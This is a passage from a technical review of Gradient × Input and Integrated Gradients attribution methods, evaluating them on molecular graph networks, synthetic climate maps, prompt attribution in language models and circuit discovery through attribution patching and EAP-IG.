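Integrated Gradients has a better record on graphs, which can represent a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours, then combines the nodes to make a prediction. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues trained such networks in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) to detect chemical groups, such as a benzene ring or a fluoride together with a carbonyl. The correct attribution highlights the atoms in those groups. They also included a solubility task based on the sum of a known weight for each atom, and three tasks with artificial graphs.

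For each combination of task, architecture and attribution method, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 network configurations and measured the attributions of the most accurate 10%, all of which had over 95% predictive performance. A bad attribution is therefore less likely to reflect a bad network than in the tests by Passemiers and colleagues. Class activation mapping (CAM) and Integrated Gradients were the most accurate methods overall, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM where the architecture allows it and Integrated Gradients as the second choice. They also tested Gradient × Input but don't recommend it.

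CAM multiplies each node's activations in the last layer by the output weights, and it needs a network that ends by pooling the nodes. In such a network, if the output is a logit, CAM is the same as Gradient × Input at the last layer, by the argument that applies to Grad-CAM on a ResNet. The weaker results for Gradient × Input on the raw graph are therefore partly due to the layer where it was applied.

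The training data also helped Integrated Gradients somewhat. Its reference input was a "null graph" with the same shape as the molecule but an unspecified type for every atom and bond. A network that has never seen such a graph may output anything, so the experimenters made null graphs from 20% of the positive examples and added them to the training set with random labels, to teach the network to treat them as neutral. This precaution is sensible, but a user who applies Integrated Gradients to an existing network can't count on it.

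They then damaged the training data to see whether the attributions would reveal it. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect one chemical group but made a second group appear alongside it more and more often. As the networks came to rely on both groups, the attributions from CAM and Integrated Gradients increasingly highlighted both, at least in the two simpler architectures. In another experiment, they shuffled some of the labels. For benzene, the accuracy of CAM's attributions fell along with the network's accuracy, but the accuracy of Gradient × Input's attributions did not track the network's well. Someone debugging a bad network with Gradient × Input might therefore see little sign of the problem in the attributions.

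The results depended on the architecture, and the most complex one gave highly variable attributions with every method. Attribution accuracy also fell later in training, even when the networks weren't overfitting. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, later applied retraining tests to graphs, using four attribution methods and five datasets. They still considered it unclear which attributions to trust.

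### Ocean temperatures and climate maps

The most favourable result for both methods comes from a problem in which every feature has an undisputed contribution. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells. The values are deviations from the seasonal average, and neighbouring cells are correlated as they are in real observations. The output is

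F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

where each Cᵢ is a line with several bends that passes through zero. No cell affects another cell's contribution, so relative to a map of average temperatures, cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ).

A fully connected ReLU network explained 99% of the variance in the output on new maps, while a linear model explained 65%. Across 100,000 test maps, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the basic version of LRP each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The average was almost zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because they measure sensitivity rather than contribution. For example, a cold patch in a region where warmth raises the output has a positive gradient but a negative contribution.

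If the network had learned the formula exactly, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would have scored 1, but Gradient × Input would not have. Suppose a cell's line has a slope of 2 up to x = 1 and a slope of 0.5 after that. At x = 3 the cell contributes 2 + 1 = 3, but Gradient × Input gives it 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. All three methods scored about 0.8, so most of the error for Integrated Gradients must come from the network, which Mamalakis and colleagues note only approximates the formula. This kind of error is easy to miss because the cells are correlated. If two neighbouring cells nearly always have the same temperature, a network that computes 2x₁ will predict almost as well as one that computes x₁ + x₂, but its attributions will be quite different.

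This is good evidence that both methods work when effects add up and zero is a meaningful reference input. It doesn't test interactions, where the methods divide the credit differently. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the approach to convolutional networks, using synthetic images to test whether a method gets the sign of each contribution right.

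Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, used more realistic data, for which the true contributions are unknown. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to identify which decade a global temperature map came from. The maps were from a climate model's simulation of 1920 to 2080. They converted each test result to a skill score, where 0 matches a random attribution and 1 is perfect.

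On the fully connected network, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP had the best faithfulness scores, though none was above 0.6. Basic LRP is equivalent to Gradient × Input in a ReLU network, so its score isn't independent evidence. All the methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness to small changes in the map. The plain gradient and its relatives did better when the experimenters randomised the network's weights, and the convolutional network showed the same trade-off. Integrated Gradients was significantly more faithful than Gradient × Input only on the fully connected network.

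The choice of method could still change a scientific conclusion. For the year 2068, DeepSHAP and basic LRP gave opposite signs to some regions of the same map, so the same region counted as evidence for the predicted decade under one method and against it under the other. Bommer and colleagues also warn about multiplying by the input when the data are deviations from an average. Gradient × Input gives a score of zero to a region at exactly its average temperature, however sensitive the network is to that region. If the rest of the world has warmed, a climate scientist may want to know about a region that has not.

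## How well do they explain which parts of a prompt a language model used?

In their standard forms, neither Gradient × Input nor Integrated Gradients reliably shows which parts of a prompt a generative language model used. Gradient scores identify useful tokens for some combinations of model and task, but do no better than random choice for others. Integrated Gradients usually does worse in deletion tests than methods that remove sentences from the prompt. The design of transformers causes part of the problem, and a small change to Gradient × Input fixes much of that part.

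### One answer, many attributions

A generative model generates one token at a time, so a 100-token answer needs 100 attributions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, which would mean 2,000 forward and backward passes for such an answer, compared with 100 for Gradient × Input. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) left Integrated Gradients out of its tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters because the method needed too much memory.

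The user also has to choose which quantity to explain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the logits of two verb forms. The scores then show why a model gave "are" a higher logit than "is", but not why it produced a verb at all. For long prompts, researchers often score whole sentences instead of tokens.

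The model also takes its own earlier output as input, which complicates attribution to the prompt. If it works through a sum before giving the answer, the answer may depend mostly on the working and only indirectly on the prompt.

### Normalisation makes the scores cancel

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly, probably made the signed sum fail on BERT. Scaling a token's vector doesn't change the output of layer normalisation, so the operation is homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the Gradient × Input scores of its inputs add up to zero.

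A simplified normalisation that only divides by the vector's length shows how Gradient × Input scores can cancel. Let F = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), which is 0.6 at (3, 4). The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so Gradient × Input gives 0.384 and −0.384. The negative score makes sense, since a larger x₂ lowers the output. But if x₁ and x₂ are two dimensions of one token's embedding, adding their scores gives the token zero, however much the model relied on it. Taking the L2 norm of the scores instead would give 0.54, because it ignores their signs.

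In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the total score on the layer's inputs therefore equals the total score on its outputs multiplied by ε/(ε + variance). If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains.

The cancellation is incomplete in most current generative models. The Llama family, for example, normalises a token's vector just before each attention step, but a residual connection carries the original vector past both, so scaling the vector still changes the output. But the path through the normalisation adds almost nothing to the token's signed sum at that layer, even if the model used the token mainly through that path.

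As the BERT results suggested, Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with a zero embedding as its reference input, but not with a nonzero one, such as a mask token's embedding.

### Attention counts some effects twice

An attention step outputs a weighted average of token vectors. To get the weights, the model compares a query from the token it is updating with a key from each token, then applies softmax. The input tokens thus affect the output through both the vectors and the weights. Gradient × Input gives each of these full credit, just as it credits each factor of x₁·x₂ with the whole product.

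Suppose two tokens have values 2 and 0, each token's key equals its value, and the query is 1. The softmax of 2 and 0 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The second token scores zero under every method in this table.

| Method | First token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when set to zero | 1.76 | 0.76 | 2.52 |
| Gradient × Input | 2.18 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
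| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.53 | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Gradient × Input, weights held fixed | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The Gradient × Input attributions sum to 0.84 more than the output. This excess is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the matching scores and the token values, which agrees with Ali and colleagues' formula. The Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the right total, because completeness holds even with softmax.

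The last two rows show two proposed fixes. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants, then run ordinary Gradient × Input on the modified network. In the normalisation example, this gives x₁ a score of 0.6 and x₂ a score of 0, which add up to the output. The method is a form of LRP, but implementing it only requires turning off differentiation through those terms, and it runs at least as fast as the unmodified version.

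The repair restores the total by ignoring real effects. The query gets no credit in the table, although setting it to zero would lower the output from 1.76 to 1. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore passes some credit back through the weights. It splits credit equally between any two quantities the network multiplies, and applies Gradient × Input only to the softmax. Its total falls short of the output because softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP treats the contribution of those equal weights as a built-in constant and assigns it to no token.

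Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, too, can be implemented as a modified Gradient × Input. Both alternatives to the default method are therefore closely related to it, and someone who already uses Gradient × Input on a transformer could switch to either with little extra computation.

### How much the repairs help

Ali and colleagues tested their changes on transformers trained for nine classification tasks, seven with text and two with graphs. In their insertion test, they started with a text made entirely of unknown-word tokens and restored the real tokens, highest-scoring first. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct label's probability for five of the text datasets. A larger area is better.

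| Dataset | Random | Gradient × Input | Fixed attention weights | Fixed normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotions | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Semaine, emotions | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

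Using both changes gave the best result on all nine datasets. Fixing the normalisation alone gave at least three quarters of the gain in every row above. Fixing the attention weights alone helped less, and made the result slightly worse on IMDB. Normalisation therefore seems to be the more serious problem in practice.

Unmodified Gradient × Input still did much better than random on all five of these datasets, and it beat every attention-based method on six of the nine. It also did well on a transformer that classified handwritten digits as graphs, even though the sum of its scores was almost anticorrelated with the output. Its insertion result there was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the repaired version. A user who only needs to know which inputs rank highest may therefore lose little when the sum is wrong. The study didn't include Integrated Gradients.

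Achtibat and colleagues later tested AttnLRP on larger models, namely Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported that it was much more faithful than existing methods. They found that Gradient × Input had low faithfulness and that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad didn't solve the problem. They blamed "gradient shattering", in which the gradients of deep networks fluctuate almost like noise between nearby inputs. But they found that this noise was pronounced in vision transformers and not visible in language models, so normalisation and softmax may better explain the poor results on text.

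All these rankings warrant caution. Arras and colleagues describe three earlier evaluations, which introduced LRP for transformers, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, and in each one the new method came first. The ALTI-Logit evaluation included both Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, so it is direct evidence against them, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Arras and colleagues compared attribution methods on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. They included Gradient × Input but left out Integrated Gradients because it takes more computation and because a user must choose a reference input and a number of steps, and cannot tell which choice is best without a known correct answer.

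### Do gradients beat random tokens?

Basu and Chakraborty compared attributions with random choices of tokens in seven open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of an input's tokens, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. For example, suppose the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on a full film review, 0.50 with no review, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. Those two words then preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the effect. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the effect than the attribution's set, so 50% is chance.

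One study tested attention weights and gradients on four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. The win rate fell below chance (50%) in 14 of the 28 gradient combinations and 4 of the 28 attention combinations. On short film reviews, the gradient for Llama 3.1 sometimes ranked an opening "a" above words such as "gorgeous" and "witty".

Three details make this result less damaging than it first appears. Three of the 18 win rates were between 48.7 and 49.6%, barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-2, the weakest model, was probably guessing on e-SNLI, since the task has three labels and the model was right only 31 to 34% of the time across three wordings of the instruction. Its gradient win rate also varied widely with the wording, at 14.7, 24.0 and 68.6%.

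The third detail, which matters most for the two methods here, is that Basu and Chakraborty don't give the formula for their gradient scores, which could be the size of the plain gradient or some form of Gradient × Input. They also don't say how they combined the scores across each token's embedding dimensions. On BERT, that choice alone could move Gradient × Input from near the top of a benchmark to below random scores. Their results show that one kind of gradient score often fails on generative models, but they don't show that Gradient × Input with an L2 norm would also fail.

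Gradients also had some of the best results in the study, including the highest win rate, 97.2%, with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. That rate was still 90.1% when the experimenters replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. With Llama 3.2 on the same task, the gradient win rate hardly changed between the two kinds of replacement (83.7 and 83.4%), while the attention win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6%. Gradients also reached 91.4% with Qwen 2.5 on long film reviews. Developers can't assume that a good result on one model or task will carry over to another, but they can check with a test against random tokens, which is simple to run and took about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card.

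Checking whether the scores look sensible to people cannot replace such a test. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top-scoring tokens overlapped with words that people had marked as justifying the e-SNLI label. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and method. Each comparison used roughly 350 to 490 examples, which is enough to detect a strong relationship but could miss a correlation smaller than about 0.14.

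One paper tested Integrated Gradients only on BERT. It describes those results as strong, but its significance test didn't distinguish the method from random tokens for any example in the five datasets.

### Influence through the model's own words

The usual way to explain a long answer is to compute an attribution for each generated token, drop the scores for earlier generated tokens, and add up the remaining scores for the prompt. Walker and Ewetz point out that this loses any influence the prompt had through intermediate steps in the answer.

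Suppose the first sentence of a prompt states that Ana has three boxes of 12 eggs, and the second states that she uses six. The model writes an intermediate step, that she starts with 36 eggs, and then answers 30. Suppose 90% of the influence on the intermediate step comes from the first sentence and 10% from the second, while 80% of the influence on the answer comes from the intermediate step and 20% directly from the second sentence. The usual method gives all the credit to the second sentence. If we trace the influence back through the intermediate step, the first sentence gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

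Their method, CAGE, does this for every generated step. It can use scores from any attribution method, but it first sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each step add up to one. If dₜ lists the direct influence of each prompt sentence on step t, and wₜᵢ is the influence of an earlier step i on step t, the total influence is

aₜ = dₜ + Σᵢ wₜᵢ · aᵢ

where the sum runs over the earlier steps. Removing the negative scores keeps the totals stable, but it also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

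They tested five attribution methods with and without the graph on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Integrated Gradients used the embedding of an end-of-text token as its reference input. The simplest competing method replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-text tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the model's answer falls.

The table shows results for school maths problems with irrelevant filler sentences added. Coverage is the fraction of the original sentences that get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit, so higher is better. The deletion columns show the area under the curve as sentences are removed, highest-scoring first, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result without the graph, then with it.

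| Model | Coverage, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, sentence replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.551, 0.635 | 0.257, 0.229 | 0.289, 0.213 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.160, 0.151 | 0.429, 0.412 | 0.285, 0.221 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.382, 0.414 | 0.310, 0.297 | 0.238, 0.184 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.582, 0.580 | 0.204, 0.196 | 0.195, 0.154 |

Without the graph, Integrated Gradients had the best coverage of the five methods on three of the four models, but coverage is a poor measure. Walker and Ewetz illustrate an example in which real and filler sentences alternate. With three real sentences and two fillers, the accepted range is from 1/6 to 1/2 of the credit. An attribution that gave each of the five sentences 1/5 would therefore have perfect coverage without distinguishing real sentences from filler. Integrated Gradients may have led only because it spread its scores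 more evenly.

Integrated Gradients did worse on deletion. The main results cover eight pairs of model and dataset, using these problems and two other datasets, one of which has questions that require several steps of reasoning. Integrated Gradients did worse than all three methods that alter the text in seven of the eight pairs without the graph, and in all eight with it. Following the influence through intermediate steps lowered its deletion area in every pair, by 3 to 13%, but lowered the area for sentence replacement by 7 to 26%.

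The deletion test probably favours sentence replacement somewhat, because both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens. However, one of the other two methods fills the gaps with plausible text from another language model, and it also beat Integrated Gradients in most cases. Removing sentences and measuring the effect therefore seems a better first choice than Integrated Gradients for explaining a whole answer in terms of prompt sentences, at least when there are few enough sentences to try each one. The study didn't test Gradient × Input.

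### Would different training help?

Some researchers think attributions are unfaithful because of how language models are trained, and that better formulas won't fix this. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when the input is changed, and the changed input is of a kind the model encountered in training.

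Gradients tend to fail the first condition, because they predict the effect of removing a word only if the network is close to linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. The second condition is a problem for Integrated Gradients, which needs a reference input that represents missing information. An ordinary generative model learns to predict the next token from the previous ones, so it never learns to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information.

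These criticisms are reasonable, but Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which has built an alternative, Steerling-8B. This model learns to fill in masked tokens at many positions, so its mask embedding comes to represent missing information. They still use Integrated Gradients to attribute its output to the prompt, with the mask embedding as the reference input. So they object to how people apply Integrated Gradients to ordinary models, not to the calculation itself.

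Training with masks only partly solves the problem. Madsen and colleagues' training covers the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, but the points between them are still blends of two embeddings, not states that the model was trained on, as they describe them. Integrated Gradients also doesn't generally compute the change in the logit when a mask replaces a token, which is how they define that token's attribution. The two can differ widely for redundant words such as "dreadful" and "unwatchable". Running Steerling-8B once more for each token, with that token masked, measures the effect of masking directly.

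## How well do they locate the components inside a language model that cause its output?

Both methods find most of the important components inside a language model, using far less computation than measuring each component's effect directly. They have a better record here than at attributing output to parts of the prompt, perhaps partly because researchers have a natural reference input, a second, closely matched prompt on which they can compare each component's activation. With this comparison, Gradient × Input becomes attribution patching and Integrated Gradients becomes EAP-IG, which did best on average in the main benchmark. However, the score for a single component can be several times too small, and some of the leads in the benchmark are less certain than they appear.

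### Activation patching

In a much-studied task called indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers can use activation patching to find the components that produce this answer. They write a second prompt in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right answer is "John". Then they run the model on the first prompt, but replace one component's activation with its value on the second. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls a lot, the component was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts.

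A component might be a single neuron, a whole MLP (the small network that processes each token's vector) or an attention head. Each attention step contains several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends measuring the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy changes only when a patch's effect crosses a threshold, and the log-probability of the correct answer ("Mary") alone can't show whether the patch also made the incorrect one ("John") more likely.

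Patching avoids one weakness of deletion tests, because it replaces a component's value with one that the component takes on some prompt. But every patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute needed to test every component grows in proportion to the number of components, which can be prohibitive for the largest models.

### Attribution patching is a form of Gradient × Input

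Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects with gradients. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the second, and M(a) the logit difference as a function of that activation. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). The first-order Taylor approximation is

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M · δ

so the estimated effect of the patch is ∇M · δ. One backward pass gives ∇M for every component, and a forward pass on each prompt gives δ.

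Apart from its sign, this is Gradient × Input with the second prompt's activation as the reference input. That version multiplies each derivative by the actual value minus the reference value, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which here is −δᵢ. The signs differ because Gradient × Input estimates how far the output would fall, while attribution patching estimates how far it would change. The derivation also determines how to aggregate the products, which caused much trouble for text classifiers. Because the aim is to estimate the effect of replacing the whole vector, the user has to add the products with their signs.

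The same idea works for connections between components. Residual connections add together the outputs of earlier components, so the input to a component v is a sum in which the output of an earlier component u is one term. If a researcher replaces u's output only where v reads it, v's input changes by a′ᵤ − aᵤ, where a′ᵤ is u's output on the second prompt. The estimated effect is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂aᵥ

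where aᵥ is the input to v. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Its usual purpose is to find a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the highest-scoring connections and compared them with circuits that researchers had already worked out. Averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered those circuits better than the earlier automated methods, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

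### Averaging the gradients

EAP inherits the saturation problem. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which the researcher measures the KL divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the original ones. Before any patch, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. EAP then gives every connection a score of zero.

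Their solution, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over blends of the two prompts. If z and z′ are the embeddings of the first and second prompts, the score of a connection is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂M(z + (k/m)(z′ − z))/∂aᵥ

EAP-IG typically uses five steps, so it takes a few times as long as EAP but is still fast. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small using 100 examples on one graphics card. This took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG.

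However, this version of EAP-IG, the standard one, called EAP-IG-inputs, loses the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The embeddings move in a straight line from one prompt to the other, but the activations they produce generally don't. For example, suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a component outputs a = x², and M = a². Both a and M rise by 1, but the gradient of M with respect to a is 2a = 2x², which averages 2/3 along the path, so the component's score is 2/3. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations themselves and gives the correct score of 1 here. It has to repeat the calculation for every layer, so a model with 32 layers needs about 32 times as many passes.

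### The main benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a challenge set. They tested 11 of the possible model-task pairs, partly because some models couldn't do some tasks.

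To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its value on a matched second prompt. If m(C) is the logit difference with only circuit C intact, m(N) the full model's, and m(∅) the value when everything is replaced, the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Each method ranks connections rather than producing a single circuit, so Mueller and colleagues built circuits of ten sizes from each ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They plotted f against size and calculated two areas. The distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The performance score is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The performance score can exceed 1 because a circuit can do better than the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

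| Task and model | Distance, EAP | Distance, EAP-IG-inputs | Distance, EAP-IG-activations | Performance, EAP | Performance, EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
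| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

All three methods are far better than random rankings, which had distance scores of 0.68 to 0.75. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average by both scores.

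EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP in average distance over the 11 rows, 0.068 to 0.075, but all of that difference comes from Qwen-2.5 on IOI. When Zhang and Wang reran six of the pairs with the official evaluation code, EAP scored 0.04 on that row instead of 0.15. EAP-IG-inputs still did better there, with 0.02, but each method won three of the six pairs. With the new EAP score in the table, EAP would be level with EAP-IG-inputs or very slightly ahead.

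EAP-IG-inputs has a much more convincing lead in performance, scoring higher in all 11 rows and all six reruns. Mueller and colleagues selected connections by the absolute value of their scores when calculating distance, but by signed scores when calculating performance. Averaging the gradients therefore seems to help mostly with distinguishing components that support the right answer from those that oppose it. With Llama-3.1 on IOI, for example, both methods have a distance of 0.01, but the performance score of EAP-IG-inputs is more than twice as high.

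Low distance scores are also weak evidence about very small circuits, because circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for 90% of the area. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more, its distance would be about 0.014, shown in the table as 0.01. A researcher who hopes to understand a circuit by hand would want to look at the curve itself.

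The choice of reference also affects these results. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP with average activations instead of those from the matched prompt, the distance got worse in every row, rising from 0.03 to 0.29 for GPT-2 on IOI. Their test replaces activations with values from the matched prompt, so it favours a method that uses the same values.

### Why exact patching doesn't always win

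Exact patching directly measures the effect of patching one connection, which EAP only estimates, but it did not consistently beat EAP. It had the best distance score for GPT-2 on IOI, 0.02, but scored 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI and 0.36 on MCQA. Mueller and colleagues could run it only on the smaller models, and they used fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain the poor scores.

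A more fundamental reason is that making a circuit removes thousands of connections together, whereas exact patching tests them one at a time. If two components do the same job, like "dreadful" and "unwatchable" in the film-review example, patching either one alone changes nothing, so exact patching can leave both out of a small circuit. EAP-IG gives both credit, so it is more likely to keep one. But it may waste a place on the other, and neither method's ranking is best at every circuit size.

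Redundancy probably isn't the full explanation. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, the equivalent of a planted-feature test. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG-activations 0.81, but exact patching scored 0.28. Redundant connections would have effects near zero, so redundancy should bring a method's score close to chance, not far below it.

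### How wrong can a single estimate be?

Circuit scores don't show whether the estimate for a particular component is accurate. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching, mostly for attention heads. The error in attribution patching begins with the second-order term of the Taylor series:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. For a single number with M = a², a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the second-order term supplies the missing 4.

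Correcting the estimates requires the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. Some earlier corrections used the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, but Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Corrections based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

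Computing δᵀHδ takes one more backward pass, to differentiate ∇M · δ, and does not require building the matrix H. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into five steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model completes the end year of a war so that it falls after the start year.

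| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Second-order, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5B), IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2 (2B), factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
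| Llama-3.1 (8B), IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |

On IOI, Integrated Gradients removes most of the error for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, but on factual recall it removes only about a fifth. A single second-order correction can overshoot badly, as it did with Pythia-410M, where the patches changed the activations too much for the Taylor series to be accurate.

The large remaining errors for Integrated Gradients are odd. In this experiment, it changes one head's activation from a to a + δ and keeps everything else fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result should equal the exact patching effect, apart from numerical error. More steps should therefore reduce the error, but on Pythia-410M it was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. On Gemma's factual recall, the errors of Integrated Gradients and the five-step correction are within 0.1 points of each other, although the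 two methods use different calculations. It looks as if both converged and the patch they modelled differed somehow from the one Zhang and Wang measured. If so, the 51.71% also overstates the error of attribution patching on that task.

### The cost of Integrated Gradients for each head

Zhang and Wang estimate that this form of Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1. It requires ten steps for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, or 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt.

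This is not a reason to avoid EAP-IG, which moves all the activations together and needs only a few passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads. The comparison also matters little in practice, because exact patching gives the true effect of each head with just one forward pass per head, or 1,024 per prompt. Someone who wants the isolated effect of each head therefore has no reason to use Integrated Gradients.

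EAP-IG's speed comes from answering a different question, which is how much each component contributes when they all change together.

### When attribution patching misses a component

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated words, which helps the model identify John as the repeated name. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by its true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because its estimate of the effect is 4.4 times too small (0.174 instead of 0.765). A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would leave it out. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

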